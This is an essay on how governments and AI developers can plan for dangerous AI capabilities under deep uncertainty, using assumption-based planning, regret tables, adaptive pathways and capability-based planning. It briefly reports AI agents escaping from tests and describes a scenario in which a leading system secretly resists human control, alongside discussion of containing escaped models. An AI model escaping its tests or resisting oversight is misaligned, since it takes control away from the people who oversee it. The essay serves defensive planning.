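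Unlike an ordinary war game, these exercises bring the group back to the present to turn its difficulties into a list of preparations. Participants in RAND's exercise about uncontrolled AI agents, for example, found that they needed a quick way to analyse AI models. People who have to name an expert and get an answer within the hour will notice that no arrangement for this exists, whereas a planner reading a document might assume that the government would "consult experts".

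The exercises also have limits as evidence. The designers choose the crisis, so participants are unlikely to discover a problem that the designers left out. A group may cope well because the scenario was easy. Failure in an exercise shows that the plan can fail, but not how likely that is. To find out whether the exercises improve real decisions, researchers would have to compare governments or teams that took part with similar ones that did not.

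### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and plans to give it only to selected defenders for six months before releasing it to everyone. The table applies the first three steps of assumption-based planning to this plan. For each assumption, it adds a hedging action and an owner, who watches the signpost and has the authority to act on it. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real developer would have to agree on its own with the owners before the six months begin.

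| Assumption | Present evidence | Signpost | Hedging action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals need at least six months to catch up | Doubtful: estimates of the lag for cyber tasks range from four to seven months | An open-weight model solves a quarter of a secret set of problems that only the restricted model could solve before | Vet a second group of defenders now, so that they can have access within a day | The developer's head of release, using tests by a government institute |
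| Nobody steals the model | Uncertain: security has improved, but Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover state programmes that target the company | Unexplained copying of the weights, or attacks using several flaws that only the model is known to have found | Agree on an emergency channel and prepare temporary protections for the worst unrepaired flaws | The developer's head of security |
| Software makers can repair the flaws in time | Doubtful: Firefox's makers repaired several severe flaws, but a correction to Brotli went unreleased for months | More serious flaws are open at the end of a month than at the start | Write a right to extend the restricted period into the plan and the defenders' contracts | A coordinator chosen by the developer and the software makers, with power to postpone the release |
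| Organisations install the repairs | Doubtful: many servers have different owners and change slowly | Fewer than 80% of a sample of hospitals and utilities have installed an urgent repair after 30 days | Keep offline backups and practise working with the affected systems disconnected | The head of operations at each organisation, with results reported to the national cyber agency |
| The model stays within its instructions | Doubtful: OpenAI's agents escaped from tests in July and September 2026 | The model tries to reach any system outside its assigned task | Run it on isolated copies of software and test a way to shut it down | The security chief at each organisation using the model, who can stop it without asking the developer |
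| Defenders do not misuse or share their access | Uncertain: vetting checks organisations better than it checks every employee | An account requests working attacks on software that its owner neither makes nor uses | Prepare to cancel one account within an hour without cutting off the others | The developer's head of customer access |

All six assumptions are load-bearing, because the plan would have to change if any of them failed. If each had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all six would hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The assumptions aren't independent in practice, since theft of the model could also give a rival the same ability. But the calculation shows why a plan can be fragile even when planners are confident in each part.

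The assumption about rivals already looks weak. If the true lag is four months, attackers will have a similar model for the last two months of the restricted period. The signpost may also come too late. Suppose open models typically take two months to go from solving a quarter of the secret problems to solving most of them. Vetting the second group of defenders takes three months, so the developer would finish a month late if it waited for the signpost. The vetting therefore has to start at once.

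The signpost for theft could miss a real theft or raise a false alarm. A careful thief might use the model without revealing any of its discoveries, and an attacker might find one of the same flaws independently. To guard against false alarms, the table requires several flaws before the alarm counts as strong evidence, but the developer should still investigate the first one.

For the assumption about repairs, the right to extend the restricted period is a hedge, and paying for more engineers would be a shaping action. The hedge stops working once a rival releases the same ability. If the assumptions about repairs and rivals both fail, the remaining protection is that hospitals have offline backups and can work with some systems disconnected (the fourth row). Before starting the six months, the developer should find out whether those preparations exist.

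An owner also needs to know beforehand what to do when a signpost appears. The polio planners went ahead even though they knew they were short of injected vaccine. A developer could likewise go ahead with a release when the number of unrepaired flaws rises in the fifth month and customers are waiting. To make that less likely, the developer has agreed, before anyone knows how much a delay will cost, that the coordinator in the third row can postpone the release.

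### Assumptions nobody lists

Planners can never know that a list of assumptions is complete. Dewar and colleagues recommend repeating the process in each round of planning to improve the list. Dewar also suggests giving it to someone new, with a note saying these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. A newcomer often adds an assumption that seems too obvious to mention.

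Some assumptions arise only after planners have made their list. In 2021 the polio programme began using a new type 2 oral vaccine that was less likely to mutate into a dangerous form. Many countries had delayed their response to outbreaks while they waited for it, and the virus spread further. By May 2024 the new vaccine had still given rise to at least 15 vaccine-derived strains, which caused 94 cases. In 2016 planners could not have listed the assumption that this vaccine was worth waiting for, because they were not expecting the vaccine. A regular review could have found the assumption as soon as countries began to act on it.

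A solution can also introduce new assumptions. If the developer asks its model to draft repairs, it now assumes that those repairs do not create further flaws and that people have time to check them. Both assumptions belong in the table as soon as the plan changes.

Organisations sometimes leave an assumption out of a plan on purpose because writing it down would cause a political argument. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider such assumptions privately if they can't do so openly. This is better than ignoring them, but a hospital that needs to prepare can't use a list it hasn't seen.

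Two teams working separately can get a rough idea of how much they have missed, using a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team lists 20 load-bearing assumptions, the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the assumptions that exist, there are 30 in total:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

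Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. The calculation assumes that each team is equally likely to find any assumption, whether or not the other team has found it. But both teams will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The error is worst for beliefs that everyone in an organisation shares. Two groups of the developer's engineers might both take it for granted that a hospital can restart its computers to install a repair, while a hospital technician would know which of those computers are keeping patients alive.

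## How can anyone plan when the world afterwards cannot be predicted?

A hospital technician can point out an assumption that the developer's engineers missed, but nobody can tell the developer how likely rivals are to catch up in four months or what AI will be able to do in three years. Planners in other fields, such as flood protection, have the same difficulty. Some of them now look for actions that would turn out tolerably well in many futures, rather than trying to identify the most likely one, and they decide beforehand what would make them change course.

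### When nobody can agree on the odds

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. An insurer can price car accidents from the records of millions of past drivers, but people facing deep uncertainty have no such record to settle their disagreements. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* extends the term to cases in which decisions made over time change the system, so planners cannot consider each decision separately.

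All of this applies to the world after a dangerous AI capability is achieved. Researchers disagree about whether automated AI research would accelerate or run out of easy improvements, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much good would be lost by delaying.

Governments usually rank dangers by multiplying likelihood by impact. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost £1 trillion. One expert puts its chance at 0.01% a year, an expected cost of £100 million, and another puts it at 2%, an expected cost of £20 billion. A flood with a 10% chance of costing £5 billion has an expected cost of £500 million. The catastrophe therefore ranks well below the flood on the first estimate, but on the second it ranks above the flood, with 40 times the expected cost. These numbers are invented, but disagreements of that size are common in forecasts about AI, and the ranking then depends mostly on which expert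 the government asked.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a study by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that an average or median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers when forecasters disagree about the rate of exponential growth. They estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and more efficient methods. If one forecaster expected fivefold growth a year and another twentyfold, their forecasts for ten years ahead would differ by a factor of about a million.

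A ranking also does not show what anyone should do. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials cannot learn from a forecast of a 20% chance whether a particular policy would change that chance. If-then commitments do not require forecasting dates, but people can still disagree about where a threshold should lie or whether a model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues note that such disagreements can block joint action in climate negotiations, and a similar argument has already arisen over Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

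### Choosing the smallest regret

*Robust decision making*, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, looks for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. One way to measure this is *regret*, the difference between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there:

regret = best score in that future − score of the chosen policy.

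Suppose the developer whose model finds software flaws is choosing between three policies. Under *early release*, everyone gets the model after three months. Under *long restriction*, only selected defenders can use it for a year. Under *conditional release*, everyone gets it once few serious flaws remain unrepaired, or once a rival offers the same ability. The developer does not know whether repairs will be fast or slow, or whether a rival will catch up early or late, which gives four possible futures.

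The scores in the table are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are better for society. The number in brackets is the regret.

| Policy | Fast repairs, late rival | Fast repairs, early rival | Slow repairs, late rival | Slow repairs, early rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 90 (0) | 85 (0) | 25 (55) | 20 (5) | 55 |
| Long restriction | 60 (30) | 50 (35) | 80 (0) | 15 (10) | 35 |
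| Conditional release | 80 (10) | 80 (5) | 70 (10) | 25 (0) | 10 |

If repairs are slow and the rival is late, early release scores 25. Long restriction would have scored 80, so the regret is 55. Conditional release is the best policy in only one of the four futures, but it never scores more than 10 points below the best policy. A developer that wanted to keep its largest possible regret small would choose conditional release.

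Suppose the developer's staff leave out the third future because they are sure that rivals will catch up soon whenever repairs are slow. The largest regret for early release falls from 55 to 5, while for conditional release it stays at 10, so the developer would choose early release. If the omitted future then arrived, the developer would have given attackers a tool they could not otherwise have had. Leaving out any one of the other three futures instead would not change the original choice.

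The table can also show how much a disagreement about probabilities matters. Suppose the four futures do have probabilities, and the three that the staff kept are equally likely. Early release then has the best average score only if the chance of slow repairs and a late rival is below about 7%, and long restriction only if that chance is above 67%. Two advisers who put the chance at 10% and 60% should therefore recommend the same policy, even though they disagree strongly about the world. Lempert and colleagues suggest using probabilities this way, to find how different they would have to be to change the conclusion.

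Small choices about the measure can also matter. Losing 5 points when the best possible score is 25 may be worse than losing 10 when it is 90. *Relative regret* accounts for this by dividing the regret by the best possible score. Even with the third future left out, conditional release does better on this measure, because its largest relative regret is 11%, compared with 20% for early release. Planners cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which measure is right.

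Real problems have far more than four possible futures. Lempert and colleagues use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of them, then search for those in which a promising policy fails. People study the failures, change the policy and run the search again. Lempert's team tried this on global economic development and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed policy did well enough across the futures they examined, so they tested policies that would adjust over time. The most promising one set environmental targets ten years ahead and revised its measures every year to reach them, unless the cost became too high. A group of experts then invented surprises to test whether the policy would still work.

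The demonstration used a simplified model of the world economy and was not offered as advice to governments. It shows how the search works, but not that the method helps leaders make better decisions.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the largest regret has faults. One very unlikely future can determine the result. An opinion held by one person counts as much as one held by a thousand, and people can distort the outcome by misstating their views. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret to guide discussion rather than to settle the decision.

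They still consider it safer to include an impossible future than to leave out a possible one. People will notice if an impossible future determines the choice, and can then remove it, but nothing would alert them to a missing one. The developer's staff would have seen a table that clearly favoured early release.

### Deciding when to change course

Conditional release did well in the table partly because it let the developer respond to events. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan a sequence of such responses. It starts from the idea that every policy stops working under some conditions, which it calls an *adaptation tipping point*. The policy's "sell-by date" is the date when those conditions arrive. This date differs from one future to another, and a rough range is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now.

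Planners then draw a diagram that resembles a metro map. Each line is a policy and ends at that policy's tipping point, and interchanges show where planners can still switch to another line. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the present policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. A and D would last a century in every climate scenario. B would last about five years before planners had to switch again. C would last the century in all but one scenario, in which planners would have to switch to another policy.

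Flood protection on the Thames has the same structure. Since the 1980s, the movable gates of the Thames Barrier have kept storm surges out of London. If the sea keeps rising, the barrier and the river walls will eventually be inadequate. Planners might raise the walls, alter the gates or build a new barrier, and some of these choices make others harder later. To plan for this, the Thames2100 project used decision trees, which are diagrams of how later choices follow from earlier ones.

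Nobody has to predict the year in which London's defences become inadequate, because planners can state the tipping point as a height of the sea. But they have to act before the sea reaches it, because a new barrier takes years to build. The time a replacement needs is its *lead time*, and it determines the trigger, the level at which work must begin:

trigger = tipping point − (rate of rise × lead time).

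Suppose, with invented figures, that London's present defences are good enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and that a new barrier takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during construction, so work has to start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, work has to start at 30 centimetres. A cautious planner would start at 30 centimetres. If the sea then rose at the slower rate, the barrier would be ready 20 years before London needed it, which would waste some money but cause no flooding.

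The same reasoning works for AI, but the margin for error is much smaller. Suppose a company's way of monitoring its models works until they can carry out tasks that would take a person 160 hours. Suppose also that this length doubles every four months and that building a replacement takes eight. The length will double twice during the work, so the company has to start at 40 hours. In general,

trigger = tipping point ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

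| Doubling time | Lead time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 40 hours |
| 3 months | 8 months | About 25 hours |
| 4 months | 18 months | About 7 hours |

If the company's models can already do 20-hour tasks, it has four months left before it must start in the first case and one month in the second. In the third, it should have started about six months ago. Shortening the doubling time by one month moves the company's trigger by more than a third, while doubling the rate of sea-level rise moved the Thames trigger by a quarter.

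AI capabilities are also harder to track than sea level. A tide gauge records the height of the sea every day, and the average changes by millimetres in a year. A company learns what an AI model can do when it tests the model, and a new model may pass the trigger and the tipping point at the same time. If a company reviewed its plan once a year, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow eightfold between reviews. Sarma and colleagues likewise think annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want officials to follow several indicators in real time and to set concrete triggers, such as AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

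Such triggers need careful wording. Two officials could read Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research that Claude "leads" and disagree about how far away 50% is, because leading research is not the same as automating it.

Switching plans can also be impossible. A city that builds higher flood walls can still build a barrier later, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot go back to keeping them private. The case for delaying publication is therefore stronger than the case for delaying a step the developer can reverse.

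When warning time is short, the most useful preparation is often to shorten the lead time for a response. A government can draft emergency powers and agree on contacts at cloud companies years before it needs them, so that the remaining work takes days. Many of the hedging actions planners choose when they test their assumptions serve this purpose.

Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders sometimes claim to be adapting when they are only postponing a hard choice or leaving it to a successor. A plan that names the trigger, the response and the person responsible makes this harder. A trigger can also relax a restriction. If repairs went faster than expected, the developer could end the restricted period early, and saying so in advance may make the restriction easier for customers to accept.

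Haasnoot and colleagues used a simulation to test their method, adaptive pathways, on a real decision about water management in the Rhine delta, and concluded only that the method was worth testing further. The evidence for it is no better than the evidence for assumption-based planning.

### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Policies for one model are easier to list than policies for a whole government facing an unknown AI emergency. *Capability-based planning*, which armed forces and civil emergency planners already use, starts with what the government would need to be able to do, such as cutting off a model's access to rented computers. "Capability" here refers to the government's abilities, not an AI system's.

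In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that applied the method to AI crises. It covered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To make the scenarios as different as possible, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each class. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the AI capability, and whether the system acted without human approval.

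This was meant to avoid a bias in earlier American planning. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism, so the list favoured capabilities useful against terrorism. Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, which across four classes would make 32 scenarios. The team worked with 28, although one of its charts shows 29.

The team also listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with something to act on, such as containing a model or restoring infrastructure. Raters judge each capability in each scenario with three yes-or-no questions:

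- *Applicable:* does the scenario create a need for it?
- *Deployable:* could a competent government improvise it in time, with no special preparation?
- *Necessary:* would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

They then give it one to three points for effectiveness and one to three for the harm that using it would cause. They write down their reasons before the scores. The team kept the scales short because finer scores from so few raters would mostly have added noise.

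A government chooses a rule that fits its priorities rather than calculating a single total. Each capability's result is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies the rule. The last column below applies the rules to an invented rating, in which cutting off an escaped model is necessary, scores three for effectiveness, and scores two for harm because it would also disconnect innocent customers.

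| Government's aim | What the capability needs | Does the cut-off qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Help without backfiring | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, harm of at most 2 | Yes |
| Change the outcome decisively | Effectiveness of 3, harm of at most 2 | Yes |
| Avoid harming third parties | Effectiveness of at least 2, harm of 1 | No |
| Leave no gap that nothing else can fill | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Yes |
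| Insure against the worst | As in the row above, counting only scenarios that threaten human survival | Only in those scenarios |

Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, did best under nearly every rule. If that held up in a larger study, a government could start on both before its ministers had agreed how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, because coordination helps in nearly every scenario but seldom ends the crisis. Mobilising institutions was decisive in about one scenario in 25, compared with almost a third for containing a deployed AI system.

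The raters judged that governments could improvise very little and that all but one of the capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government that had prepared 11 of them might still fail.

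These results are weak evidence about what governments need. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. The raters belonged to the team, which had also written the scenarios and designed the scales. Nobody has seen a government respond to an AI system that has escaped control, so the ratings for that class are informed guesses. Mengesha and colleagues say that they do not hold strongly to the results and that the pilot mainly shows how the method would work.

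Rating all 1,820 combinations of the 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would take a lot of experts' time. Answering all five questions for each would take up to 9,100 judgements per rater. The team suggests sharing the work among many experts. It also tried using language models as raters but says someone would first have to check them against human experts.

Even with more raters, the choice of which scenarios to write would implicitly weight the results. The team gives each scenario equal weight to avoid guessing at probabilities, but if a library contains ten scenarios about escaped models and five about engineered viruses, the results will favour measures against escaped models, just as the American list favoured measures against terrorism.

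The method also lacks triggers for when to act. Mengesha and colleagues left them out on purpose and call this a real limit. A government could learn from the finished table that it needs a way to cut off cloud computers, but not whether to pay for it this year or in five years. Adaptive pathways could supply the timing. The government would estimate how long the preparation takes and work back from the point at which it would need to be ready.

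### Do AI scenarios lead to decisions?

Several organisations have written sets of scenarios for officials to plan with. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four. The British government's newest set, Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has five:

- *Slow Burn:* progress slows, few organisations give AI much autonomy, and defences mostly keep up with attacks.
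- *Open Frontier:* progress slows, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones and misuse spreads.
- *Augmented Growth:* AI can do most remote work, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- *Transformation Economy:* AI reaches a similar level but replaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- *Take-Off:* AI surpasses experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

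The scenarios combine six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, and how far countries cooperate. The office does not assign probabilities to the scenarios, which is appropriate when uncertainty is deep. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see how they perform in each scenario.

A small set of scenarios leaves out many futures. The Government Office for Science's first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), started from five uncertainties with two extremes each, or 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The new set has six uncertainties, which would give 64 combinations. In its only scenario with the highest level of capability, companies have stopped publishing their best models' weights, so none of the five combines extremely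 capable AI with wide access to it. That combination matters most to anyone worried about how fast capabilities spread, and a policy that works in all five scenarios could still fail there.

The office says that departments across government have used the earlier scenarios to test policies. This shows demand for the scenarios, but not that any policy changed as a result. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the 2026 set for exploring possible worlds rather than what the government must be able to do in them, though they accept that this may be a necessary first step. They roughly checked their own crisis scenarios against the five worlds and found that each could happen in at least two.

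Officials can use a scenario to make a decision by putting its details into a calculation. In the Transformation Economy scenario, open-weight models are about 18 months behind the leading ones. If software makers learn of a new capability after one month and need six more to finish their repairs, they finish 11 months before open-weight models have it. The Open Frontier scenario gives no figure for the lag, but if it were two months, users would be exposed for five months. Funding faster repairs would therefore do little good in the first scenario and a great deal in the second. An official could then ask how much the funding would cost, and whether the country could withstand the consequences of planning for the wrong scenario.

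*From AGI to ASI* is less directly tied to any decision. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), which they informally define as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Developers might enlarge existing systems, discover a new approach, combine many AI agents, or have AI improve itself, and several of these could happen together. Genewein and colleagues also discuss what might slow each route and pose research questions about what remains unknown. They suggest that AI might bring a series of large changes to society instead of a single one, which is another reason not to build a plan around one milestone.

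One of its estimates is useful to planners because it doesn't depend on the best models improving further. Genewein and colleagues think the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A small group could then afford what only a large company can afford now. The trend may slow, and an attacker facing defenders with newer models may need a newer model too. Still, defences that take a long time to put in place, such as replacing encryption, look worthwhile whether progress continues or stalls, which is the kind of conclusion robust decision making is meant to find.

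### Is a plan for every future too weak for the worst one?

The regret table supports the criticism that a plan which performs reasonably well everywhere may be hopeless in a catastrophe. With slow repairs and an early rival, conditional release scores only 25 out of 100, yet it has zero regret because the other two policies score even lower. Regret compares a policy with the alternatives on the list, so a low figure may mean only that nobody has thought of a good policy.

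Suppose someone adds a fourth policy: conditional release, plus money for repair engineers and for offline backups at hospitals. Because the preparations cost money, it scores 5 points less than ordinary conditional release in the three milder futures, but it scores 55 in the worst one. The largest regret is now 30 for ordinary conditional release and 15 for the new policy. The developer should therefore prepare for the worst future, a conclusion that could not be drawn from the first table. Planners can guard against missing such an option by looking at the scores as well as the regret, and by searching for new policies wherever every existing one does badly.

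Preparing for the worst scenarios may take less extra planning than one would expect. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, nine of the 13 rated capabilities were already useful in global catastrophes that did not threaten human survival. The other four, which became useful only in the worst scenarios, were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. There are too few ratings to rely on, but they suggest that planners might be able to prepare for the worst by adding a few specific capabilities to a plan for lesser catastrophes, without needing a second plan.

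Sarma and colleagues think that preparing for hard scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones. Offline backups, for example, help a hospital after a fire as well as after a cyberattack. But Britain's plans for pandemic influenza were of little use against COVID-19. Preparing for a severe scenario helps a country handle milder versions of the same problem, but not necessarily a different problem.

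Some precautions are also incompatible, so no plan can include them all. A government cannot choose both a 90-day wait and the open-ended halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants. Lempert and colleagues expect that even the best available plan will fail to cover some futures. They want leaders to examine those futures and say openly that they are betting against them. A government that chooses a short wait is betting that researchers can learn to control superintelligence while companies keep building towards it. A halt would delay the benefits of superintelligence, so a government that chooses one is betting that the delay is acceptable.
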